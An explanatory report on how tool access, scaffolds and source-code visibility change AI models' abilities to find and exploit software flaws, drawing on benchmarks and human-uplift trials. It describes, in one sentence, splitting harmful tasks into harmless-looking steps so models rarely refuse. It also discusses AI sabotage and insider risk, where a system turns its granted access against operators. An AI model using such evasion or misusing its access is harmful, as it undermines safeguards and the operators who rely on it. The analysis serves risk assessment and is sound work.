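# How tool access changes what AI systems can do in cyber attack and defence

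## Tools, source code and the two kinds of risk

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can help with computer security by explaining, suggesting and drafting, but a person has to act on its output. Developers and users now often connect such models to other software, so that a model's output can start programs, open files or send traffic over a network. Tool access is the general name for these connections and covers every way a model can act or observe beyond producing text, including a command-line shell, a debugger (a program that pauses other programs and shows their memory), a web browser and a network connection.

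A model can have quite different cyber capabilities with tools and without them, and AI companies write their safety rules with this in mind. One of the two conditions in OpenAI's highest cyber-risk level, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reproduces, concerns a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. (The Forum is an industry body of AI developers.)

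Nine experiments and real incidents from 2024 to 2026 give an idea of how much each kind of access adds. They also bear on two disputes, over whether source code, the human-readable text of a program, helps the program's defenders more than its attackers, and whether tools raise the same worries when a person misuses an AI system as when the system acts against its operators. A few ideas from software security come first, illustrated with one small invented flaw.

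### One flaw, two paths

Suppose a clinic runs a booking program. A patient enters a name, and the program copies it into a space in memory that holds 64 characters. The programmer forgot to check the length first, so a name of 200 characters runs past the end of the space and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone break a security rule. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *vulnerability* more broadly to include weak security procedures and internal controls.

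Knowing about the flaw gives an attacker little, since a 200-character name will most likely just crash the program. To gain something, the attacker needs an exploit, a working input or program that uses the vulnerability to produce an effect. For example, if the memory next to the name records whether the visitor is a member of staff, an input that overwrites that record with the right value would give a stranger staff rights. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* therefore treats finding flaws and developing exploits as separate capabilities, and notes that an attacker needs both.

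Real exploits for memory flaws often require careful manipulation of a program's data and memory layout, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Protections such as address space layout randomisation, which shuffles the positions of things in memory, take effect only when the program runs and are not visible in the vulnerable code. Someone trying to get past them may therefore have to observe the program as it runs. By contrast, a few lines of code can be enough to exploit a simple flaw in a web application.

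An exploit works on one program and is only part of an intrusion, the larger operation in which an attacker gets into a system and does something there. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard model with seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (keeping a channel open to the captured machine) and actions on objectives. In the clinic's case, the attacker has to learn that the clinic uses this booking program, and after breaking in still has to get from the booking machine to the patient records and copy them out. Rodriguez and colleagues assess each stage by the time, labour and knowledge it takes and how easily it can be repeated. They argue that the main danger from AI is a steep drop in the effort needed for stages that used to be demanding. If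 so, a model that is very good at finding flaws may reduce the effort of a whole attack less than one would expect from its test scores, because the attacker still has to carry out the other stages.

Once defenders know about the same missing check, a programmer writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. A sensible patch here rejects any name longer than 64 characters. A poor one blocks only the input that the first attacker sent, so a variation still works, a mistake that CSET describes as "patch the exploit". The programmer can also easily put the check in the clinic's web form and forget that the phone app reaches the same copying routine by another route. A sound patch has to work on every route to the flaw without slowing the program down or breaking something else.

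Then the clinic has to install the patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix yet available, while an n-day is one whose fix is public but not installed everywhere. (Some writers use "zero-day" only for flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.) The booking flaw becomes an n-day when the patch comes out and remains one as long as any clinic runs the old version.

Defenders can also use exploits to assess severity, decide what to patch first and check that protections work, according to *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of how well AI agents turn vulnerabilities into exploits. They can run an exploit against the patched program to see whether it still succeeds, although CSET points out that a failed exploit does not prove the program safe. Attack and defence therefore require almost the same skills, but an attacker can stop at one working exploit and one unpatched machine, while the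 defenders of the booking program must continue until every clinic has updated.

### How a model becomes an agent

A model that reads the booking program's code may well report that the copying routine is missing a check. It may also be wrong, because another part of the program might already cut every name to 64 characters. Careful reading could settle the question if the model can see enough of the code, but running the program with a long name is quicker and more convincing.

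To do this, the model needs a scaffold (or harness), which is software that runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and keeps it working over many steps. The scaffold first sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model still only writes text, so it writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to start the booking program and enter 200 characters. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the outcome to the text so far and calls the model again. The model's next request can then depend on whether the program crashed, printed an error or carried on as normal. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The most basic scaffold is a few lines of code, which an Anthropic guide to testing tools describes as a loop that alternates between calls to the model and calls to tools.

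An agent is a model that runs in a scaffold and chooses each action based on the results of the last. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance. According to the guide, errors can compound over a long run, and an agent needs "ground truth" from its surroundings at each step, such as the output of code it has just run, to judge its progress.

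A verifier, an automatic check that a claimed finding is real, is a good source of ground truth in security work. The classic example is a crash that the agent can reproduce on demand. An agent with a verifier can make many wrong guesses, since each uses only computing time, whereas without one a person has to sort the real findings from the false ones. But a crash detector catches only flaws that cause crashes. If the booking program showed one patient another patient's appointments, it would not crash, and the agent would need some other way to recognise that a rule had been broken.

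Seemingly minor details of a scaffold can affect how well a model performs. While Anthropic's engineers were building an agent for a test of software repair, the model made mistakes with file locations after moving to a different folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only full file paths, and the mistakes stopped, even though the model was the same. A test score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the lack of standard practice here makes results from different developers hard to compare.

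Evaluators use several kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string, but the challenge gives it an explicit goal, which real attackers have to work out for themselves. A cyber range is a simulated network where evaluators can safely try a many-step attack, but the Frontier Model Forum observes that agents on cyber ranges face no defenders. Neither test measures uplift, which is how much better a person does on a task with AI than without it. Measuring uplift requires a trial with human participants.

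### What the model can do and what it can see

People use the word "access" to mean both what a model can do and what it can see of its target. A model may only produce text, or it may run ordinary code, use specialist security tools such as debuggers and fuzzers (programs that feed other programs many unusual inputs), or reach a live network. It may see the target's source code, the compiled program or only the running service.

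The booking flaw looks different in each view. In the source code, a reader can find the line that copies the name and notice that no check comes before it. The compiled program, which the computer executes, is a long run of machine instructions without the programmer's comments and usually without the original variable and function names. The flaw is still there but takes more work to find. An outsider who can only use the running service sees at most a symptom, such as a page that fails to load after someone enters a very long name.

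Security testers have white-box access when they can see a program's source code and design, and black-box access when they can only send inputs to the running program and observe its outputs. Grey-box access is black-box access plus some inside knowledge, such as the login for a user account. XBOW (2026), a company that sells automated security testing, notes that attackers usually have black-box access, while customers who commission a penetration test (a mock attack on their own systems) often hand over the code.

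White-box access can lack information that black-box access provides. Someone with the source code but no running copy cannot see how a clinic using the program has configured it or which protections the clinic's computer applies. Skill with one kind of access also does not guarantee skill with the other. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, caution that results from tests in which models analyse source code do not reliably carry over to settings where attackers cannot get the code. A high score on a test with open code is therefore weak evidence about the danger to a closed system.

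Access to tools and access to source code also vary independently. A user can paste an entire program into a chatbot that has no tools, and an agent with a live network connection may see only its target's login page. If an experiment gives a model a debugger and the source code together, nobody can tell from the result which one made the difference.

Most of the nine cases cover one or two combinations of what a model can do with its tools and what it can see, such as source code. In Project Naptime, a framework from Google's Project Zero team, Glazunov and Brand (2024) tried to reproduce the systematic approach of a human security researcher. Their model had source code and specialist tools, while models in the earlier tests used for comparison had only the code. Two cases gave defenders both strong tools and source code: Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview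 model to selected security partners, and the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. XBOW compared models that had the source code, the live site or both. In research on compiled programs and patches, models have tools but no source code.

Three other cases concern how people or agents used their access. Attackers used coding agents against live systems in 2025 and 2026. In the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents used their tools to do things outside their task. AI systems also now write code for the companies that develop them, with access to the source code.

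The remaining two cases each span more than one cell of the grid. The first is a pair of studies from RAND, a US research organisation, one of a chatbot and one of a coding agent, which fall in different rows. In the second, Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, and NHS England, which runs the English health service, closed public access to source code in response to AI, to try to move outsiders from the left-hand column towards the right.

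| | Source code (Cal.com and NHS England: closed to outsiders) | Compiled program | Running service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (RAND: chatbot) | Project Naptime: the comparison without tools | | |
| Run code (RAND: coding agent) | AI that writes its developer's code | | |
| Specialist tools | Project Naptime; Project Glasswing; AI Cyber Challenge; XBOW: code only | Compiled programs and patches | |
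| Live network | XBOW: code and live site | | XBOW: live site only; attackers with coding agents; Hugging Face breach |

This classification is approximate, because an attacker who starts with a running service may later steal its source code, and a coding agent at an AI company may also have network connections.

### Who chooses the tools

The grid leaves out who is trying to do what. Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to do harm. Control risk is the risk that an AI system takes actions its operators did not authorise and cannot prevent or reverse. Sabotage risk is the part of control risk in which the system damages or weakens the work or systems it was trusted with.

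*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity (2026)* describes misuse as a case in which the user supplies the harmful objective and the system may be following instructions perfectly well. It writes the user's capability with AI help as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

where $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the AI system and $X$ is the outside access available to the process. Nobody has calibrated the function $f_{\text{amp}}$, and the formula does not assume that help always improves the result. Its use is in keeping $X$ separate from the model. Two people with the same chatbot can differ greatly in what they can do if one of them also has a scaffold and a route into the target's network.

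In misuse, the attacker chooses the tools. Debuggers, fuzzers and scaffolds are ordinary software, and an attacker can run them on their own computer while sending requests to a model elsewhere. The model's developer can refuse those requests or close the account, but removing the shell from its own chatbot does little to stop an attacker who already has one. It is harder for an attacker to get what the target holds, such as private source code, passwords and access to its internal network.

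An AI system working inside an organisation often has those things, because the operator granted them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) compares such a system to an employee whose authorised access makes harm possible, whether intended or not. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 likewise defines sabotage by what an AI does with powerful access within an organisation. The operator can reduce this risk by granting less access, for example by keeping the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited files and network connections. But the agent can then do less of the work the operator wanted it for.

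The two kinds of risk also differ in motive. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence about risks inside AI companies into means, motive and opportunity, and count an AI system's permissions under opportunity. A person who misuses AI already has a motive, but whether an AI system would use its permissions against its operator depends on the system itself and is contested. Pistillo and colleagues think the danger is serious enough that governments should monitor AI models as they monitor staff, but concede that bad behaviour in adversarial tests does not necessarily mean the same behaviour in real use.

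So the same permission can matter more for one kind of risk than for the other. The booking program's source code helps someone attacking the clinic from outside find the missing length check. An AI system that writes the program for the clinic's supplier could leave the check out, and it would need only the right to edit the code, not a debugger or a network connection.

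## Project Naptime: one model with and without a debugger

In 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, published what was probably the first clear measurement of how much tools add to a model's security skills. Glazunov and Brand gave AI models a debugger and a few other tools, then repeated tests on which models had scored close to zero. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the top score on one group of tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum, and on another from 0.24 to 0.76.

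These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and the test programs were tiny. But the experiment is still useful for seeing how tools help a model, and how easy it is to give them too much of the credit.

### Meta's tests and Google's tools

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta created the tests for *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) to track how well models exploit software flaws. A model may have seen any published puzzle during training, so they wrote generators that produce new programs at random, each about 100 lines long and containing a flaw.

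Glazunov and Brand used two groups of these tests. In the buffer overflow tests, the program has the same kind of flaw as the clinic's booking program, and an overlong input overwrites a number stored nearby. A model scores 0.5 for overwriting the number and 1 for changing it to the required value. The "advanced memory corruption" tests have more varied flaws, and a model scores 1 if its input crashes the program and 0 otherwise.

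Bhatt and colleagues at Meta showed each model the whole source file and asked for an input that would exploit the vulnerability. The model had to reply with only the input and no written reasoning, and it could not run the program. Most models scored 0 on the buffer overflow tests. The researchers concluded that models "have a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their present state.

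Glazunov and Brand thought the format of the tests was unrealistically hard. Human researchers form a guess about a flaw, try it out and revise it, often many times. They built Naptime, a scaffold with four tools, to let a model work in the same way:

- The code browser returns the source code of any function the model asks for and lists the places where the program uses it.
- The Python interpreter does exact calculations and builds inputs for the program.
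- The debugger runs the program on an input, pauses it at a chosen line and returns the values of variables there.
- The reporter lets the model give up or claim success, and a claim of success triggers an automatic check, typically for a crash.

The researchers also built the test programs with AddressSanitizer, a standard tool that stops a program and reports an error when the program uses memory it should not. Each run could last up to 16 steps.

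### A wrong guess and its correction

The appendix to Glazunov and Brand's post contains the full log of one run. The program in that run takes as input a number, the length of a text, and the text itself. It then copies the text into a 32-character space without checking that the text fits.

Under Meta's rules, the model answered with four Bs followed by 32 As. The answer fails because the program never reaches the faulty copy. The program reads the Bs as the number and the first four As as the length, which comes to more than a billion characters. The input is shorter than that, so the program stops.

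With Naptime, the model read through the program function by function and correctly identified the unchecked copy. It then made almost the same mistake as before. Its short Python script built an input with a length and a long text but left out the number at the start, so the program again read "AAAA" as the length. This time the debugger returned the program's output, which included the absurd length and an error message about the text. The model worked out that a part was missing, added it and ran the program again. AddressSanitizer reported an overflow, and the model claimed success.

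The model had therefore found the flaw before it ran anything. It was wrong about the layout of the input, and running the program once was enough to correct the mistake. The run ended with a crash, though, which is far from a useful exploit.

### How much of the gain came from the tools

The score of 0.05 came from a single attempt without tools, while the 1.00 came from ten or more attempts with them. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several theories about a flaw within one run, but this was very inefficient, so they started many separate runs and used an automatic check to pick out any that succeeded. They also let the model write out its reasoning. The tools, the number of attempts, the automatic check and the room for reasoning all changed together.

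Repeated attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Repeated attempts can raise the success rate this much without better reasoning, provided that a reliable verifier picks out the attempt that worked.

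Glazunov and Brand also gave the models up to 20 attempts under Meta's original rules, so the figures in their post can be used to check this explanation. The results for GPT-4 Turbo were as follows.

| Tests and conditions | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, no tools | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, no tools but with AddressSanitizer | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
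| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption with shortcut removed, no tools but with AddressSanitizer | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption with shortcut removed, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, the model did far better in one attempt with Naptime than in 20 without it, so repeated sampling cannot explain the result. Every success without tools earned only half marks, because the input was roughly the right length but did not set the number correctly.

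The evidence from the memory corruption tests is weaker. The earlier top score of 0.24 belonged to a different model, and GPT-4 Turbo's own score in Meta's paper was 0.16. AddressSanitizer alone doubled that to 0.32 by detecting memory errors more consistently. Some of the programs also had an unintended shortcut. A check crashed them on certain unexpected characters, so a model could cause a crash without finding the intended flaw. Once Glazunov and Brand removed the check, Naptime's score after 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55, compared with 0.32 without tools. On a single attempt, Naptime hardly helped GPT-4 Turbo, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with it (0.22) than without it (0.27).

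Tools helped much more over 20 attempts than over one, probably because the model's chance of success varied between tests, whereas the formula assumes it was the same for all of them. If GPT-4 Turbo had had a 32% chance on each of the original memory corruption tests, 20 attempts would have solved almost all of them, but its score without tools levelled off at 0.42. Evidently it could solve some tests easily and others not at all. With Naptime the score kept rising with more attempts, which suggests that the tools gave the model at least a small chance on many more tests.

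The experiment cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of having room to reason, because every model that could write out its reasoning also had the tools. When the researchers added a sentence to the instructions telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability, its buffer overflow score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime on these tests, scoring 0.21 after 20 attempts with it and 0.19 without it. Glazunov and Brand think a model must reach a certain level of capability before it can reliably combine several tools in one run.

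The shortcut in the memory corruption tests shows that an automatic check can confirm that a program crashed without confirming that the model found the intended flaw. Similarly, retrieving the hidden string in a capture-the-flag challenge doesn't prove that the model exploited a flaw. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) covers 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 such challenges, and the records of the agents' actions confirmed a real exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the strings they retrieved. The 64% in the calculation above is therefore a best case, since it assumes that the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

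### Reading Linux code without tools

A year after Naptime, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, described a search for vulnerabilities using a model without tools. He gave OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, source code from ksmbd, a component of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that shares files over a network. o3 could not run the code or look up any other kernel code.

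Heelan first tested o3 on a flaw he had already found by hand, a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. He selected about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told o3 which kind of flaw to look for and asked it not to report anything doubtful. Over 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and raised 28 false alarms. (Heelan's figures add up to 102, not 100.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100 and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none.

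With an 8% chance per run, 20 runs would find the flaw at least once about 81% of the time. But at Heelan's rates they would produce one or two correct reports and five or six false ones. He had no verifier to tell them apart, so someone who knows the kernel would have to read them all.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, enough to cover all the commands that ksmbd accepts, and it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. Another report from these runs described a similar flaw that he had not known about. One connection can log a user off and release the user's data while another connection is still using it. This was a zero-day, and Heelan believed it was the first publicly discussed flaw of its kind that a language model had found. He put the signal-to-noise ratio of this search at about 1 to 50. Some of o3's reports on the original flaw also showed that his proposed patch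 would not fully fix it, which he had missed.

A strong enough model can thus find a serious flaw in real software just by reading the code, at least when an expert chooses the code and the type of flaw. Heelan did not repeat the search with tools, so his results don't show how much tools would have helped. He wrote, in reply to a comment on the post, that 99% nonsense would not matter if one could filter it out. Such a filter would be harder to build for the logoff flaw than for Meta's test programs, because the error appears only when two connections act with particular timing.

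### Special tools or a plain shell

By 2026, general coding agents normally came with a shell, which lets them write and run their own scripts and start a debugger if the computer has one. So a more useful comparison today is between a plain shell and tools built for security work. Several recent tests keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold or the tools, but few isolate a single tool.

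Special tools helped older models. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes an agent with an interactive set of tools. The agent performed clearly worse when it had a basic command line instead.

A comparison using a much newer model gave a different result. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three scaffolds on ten tasks. In each task the agent had the source code of a real open-source project and had to find an input that crashed it. With OpenCode, a general coding scaffold, the model solved all ten for a total of $8.58. With EnIGMA, a security scaffold that has its own commands for debugging and for decompiling (turning a compiled program back into something like source code), it solved five for $21.06. The third scaffold, the agent from the Cybench set of capture-the-flag challenges, passes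 plain commands to a shell. With it, the model also solved five, for $49.34.

These results do not show that debugger commands make an agent worse. All the agents ran on computers with a debugger installed, so EnIGMA's commands only offered a different way to use one. Lu and Chen suspect that two of the scaffolds did worse because they simply cut off the older parts of a long session, which may have forced the model to repeat work. The sample was also small, with ten tasks each run once.

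Lu and Chen then tried four add-ons from earlier research, including one that suggests likely flaws and one that reports which parts of the program an input has reached. They tested these on the three scaffolds and on OpenAI's Codex, which used a different model. Over 160 runs, agents with the add-ons solved 14 tasks that the same agent had failed without them, but failed 21 that it had solved without them. Lu and Chen attributed only about 9% of the 67 failures in their study to trouble using tools or constructing the input. Agents failed much more often because they had not understood the code or worked out what would trigger the flaw.

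The ability to run the program still seems to matter a great deal. In 38 of the study's 200 runs, the agent never saw the result of running the program on an input it had made, and all 38 failed. Some of these agents may have been stuck long before they had an input to test, but the pattern fits the Naptime log, in which the model corrected its mistake after seeing a single result.

In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), some government AI institutes gave two models capture-the-flag challenges and removed one of their general tools, either the one for shell commands or the one for Python. Success rates fell, but mostly not by much, because Python and the shell were both still on the computer. A model without the shell tool could run shell commands from a Python script, and the other way round. These workarounds used many more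 tokens (the pieces of text that models process). On one set of challenges, removing the Python tool increased token use about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. The instructions still listed the missing tools, which probably added to the increase.

Scaffolds that offer much the same tools can still produce considerably different results. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) tested three general coding agents, all using GPT-5, on 104 web challenges in which the agent could reach only the running site. Codex solved 70 in its first pass, Pi 58 and OpenCode 57. Codex also cost more than twice as much per pass, so some of its lead may come from doing more work. A second pass brought its total to 81, so trying again added nearly as many solves as choosing Codex over the other scaffolds.

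Dhakal and colleagues also compared Codex with published results from penetration-testing scaffolds, which add features such as security-specific planning and memory. These scaffolds can raise the score, but repeated runs of the plain Codex agent matched or exceeded some of them. The plain agent also improved substantially with newer models. Adding security advice to its instructions did not help.

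*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two scaffolds with the same tools and the same limit on tool calls. The model solved 31 of 70 tasks in Claude Code and 20 in OpenCode, which had done well in Lu and Chen's tests. Most of the gap came from Linux tasks, and on one group of Windows tasks the model solved six in OpenCode and five in Claude Code. The choice of scaffold matters, but no scaffold is best for every model and task.

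A limit on an agent's running time or spending can matter just as much. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code completed 15.7% of tasks from start to finish with the limit and 26.2% without it. A comparison of two toolsets under a tight limit may therefore partly measure which one reaches the limit sooner.

Differences between models can be much larger than any of these. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and gave them the source code and the patch for each flaw. The basic scaffold offered little more than a shell, file access and a verifier, on a computer with standard debuggers. In this scaffold, none of the eight publicly available models used any of the flaws to run code of its choice. GPT-5.5 came close on one and succeeded in OpenAI's own scaffold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview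 succeeded on 18 of the 41 in the basic scaffold. Lee and Brumley concluded that scaffold features such as better management of long sessions can save time and money, but that lacking them does not appear to be what holds models back.

A strong model can therefore now get most of what Naptime added in 2024 from a shell on an ordinary developer's computer. Specialised security tools can still make the work cheaper. Lu and Chen found that their own interface cut costs by 18% to 24% without lowering success rates. But withholding such tools from an agent that still has a shell probably doesn't reduce its abilities by much.

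## RAND's two studies: a chatbot against a coding agent

Naptime and later tests like it measured models working alone. Judging the risk of misuse also requires knowing how much better people do with AI, and whether that depends on the AI's tools. Two RAND studies bear on this. In the first, a randomised trial, people with AI chatbots did somewhat better at simulated attacks than people without them, but the difference could mostly have been chance. In the second, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it solved every one in under an hour.

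A coding agent probably helps novices far more than a chatbot does. The contrast between the two studies suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the agent also ran on newer models and the researchers operated it themselves.

### The trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack.

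Only half of the participants could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. AI's estimated effects on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

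A rough calculation shows how a gain of 18 points can fail to reach significance in a trial of this size. Suppose that half the participants were novices and all of them tried the easiest chain, which would put about 39 novices in each group. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the completion rates with and without AI, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{39} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{39}}$$

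or about 11 points if both rates are near 50%. The 95% confidence interval would then run from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. A result like that is compatible with no benefit at all, but also with a very large one. The harder chains give even less information about uplift, since a chatbot could have helped people a good deal and still left them short of the end.

Aguirre and colleagues did see signs that AI helped. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which they call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than an equal boost on every task. Novices who completed a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences weren't significant either.

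*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, counted steps instead of completed attacks and found a clearer effect. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, with either AI-written code or only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant when analysed task by task, which the researchers attributed to having only eight tasks. As in RAND's trial, the weaker participants seemed to benefit most.

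Refusals probably reduced the uplift that RAND measured. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at some point, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. How often models refuse depends partly on how people ask. When Che and colleagues split harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps, the models they tested rarely refused.

### The same challenges with Claude Code

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The human participants had been given eight hours. The agent took less than an hour per challenge, and the model fees for all the challenges totalled less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to get past hung processes.

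Sperisen and colleagues conclude that challenges that were beyond novices and fairly technical users in 2025 are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

The first conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment, because no novices operated the agent. A novice might give up during installation or not recognise a hung process. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installation can still be daunting, but point out that a chatbot can help with it.

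The runs were also not all independent. One model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money, so not all of the times and costs are for an attack from scratch. In real attacks, too, a system that its owner has only partly cleaned up may be easier for the next intruder.

Finally, nobody was defending the targets, whereas in a real company someone might notice the intrusion and cut the attacker off. Sperisen and colleagues say that capture-the-flag challenges may be close to saturation, the point at which they are too easy to measure further progress, and call for tests with active defenders. But the agent may have done well because their challenges happened to suit it. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code solved only 19 of 30 web challenges and struggled with the same categories as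 the agents they had built.

### What the agent took over from the person

A chatbot can suggest a command, but the user has to run it. If the command fails, the user has to notice, work out which part of the output matters, copy it back and ask again. A coding agent runs the command, checks the output and tries again if it fails, without needing the user to do any of these steps.

Researchers from IBM and William & Mary, a US university, recorded how people handle these steps during a real contest. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour capture-the-flag event on campus and gave 41 of the 95 contestants a chat assistant that logged their conversations. Before the event, most of the 41 said they preferred to understand a command before running it. During the event, users took a median of 23 seconds to reply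 to the assistant's suggestion with the output, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these users were essentially an interface between the AI and the computer.

Many users were not very good at relaying information between the challenge and the chatbot. Novices often pasted in the challenge and asked the model to solve it, leaving out details it needed. On harder challenges, they could spend a long time pursuing a wrong idea. Stronger players explained their own theories and passed on relevant error messages. Users with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for those with less. Less experienced users also accounted for 91% of the cases where the chatbot's safety rules got in the way.

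An agent gets much of the missing detail by running commands and reading the results. It also keeps going until it reaches a limit on time or money, whereas a person may lose patience. This could explain why AI in RAND's trial helped novices most at the start of an attack chain. A chatbot can get someone started, but a long attack gives the person more chances to make a mistake or give up.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Users with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction. These were ordinary sessions, not attacks, but they suggest that skill still matters when the agent runs the commands.

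### Separating the model from the tools

Let $S$ be the share of novices who complete a chain. The difference between novices with an older chatbot and novices with a newer agent has two parts:

$$S_{\text{new, agent}} - S_{\text{old, chat}} = (S_{\text{new, agent}} - S_{\text{new, chat}}) + (S_{\text{new, chat}} - S_{\text{old, chat}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of tool access with the newer models, and the second is the effect of better models in a chat window. RAND measured $S_{\text{old, chat}}$ in its trial, and the re-test gives an optimistic estimate of $S_{\text{new, agent}}$. But we can't tell how large each effect is without $S_{\text{new, chat}}$, the success rate of novices who use the newer models as chatbots.

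A better experiment would randomly assign novices to work without AI, with a chatbot, or with an agent that runs on the same model as the chatbot. Everyone would get the same challenges, the same amount of time and a computer to run commands on, and the model would have the same safeguards in both forms. Researchers would also run the agent alone, to see whether novices improve or worsen its results. Ideally they would repeat the experiment with an older model, since tools may do little for a model too weak to use them, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo in Naptime.

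Tang and colleagues came fairly close to this design. They ran four agents on the same 17 new challenges, using the three Claude models that contestants could choose in the chat assistant. The best agent, a commercial one running Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges in about four hours of running time for about $95, and would have come second among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model solved 11 and would have tied for third.

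Their results suggest that tools would have made a large difference even with the models in RAND's trial. One of those models, Opus 4.1, would have come fifth in the contest in the commercial agent. But tools were not enough by themselves, since no agent running the weaker Haiku 3.5 solved more than 3 of the 17 challenges. The choice of scaffold also mattered, as Sonnet 4.5 solved only 3 in the Cybench scaffold.

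The comparison was still not randomised. The contestants, many of whom were not novices, worked in teams and chose their own models, and not all of them joined the study. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, and for Claude Code the researchers reported the best result from six versions of the instructions. The agents' lead over a typical team may therefore overstate the benefit of tool access.

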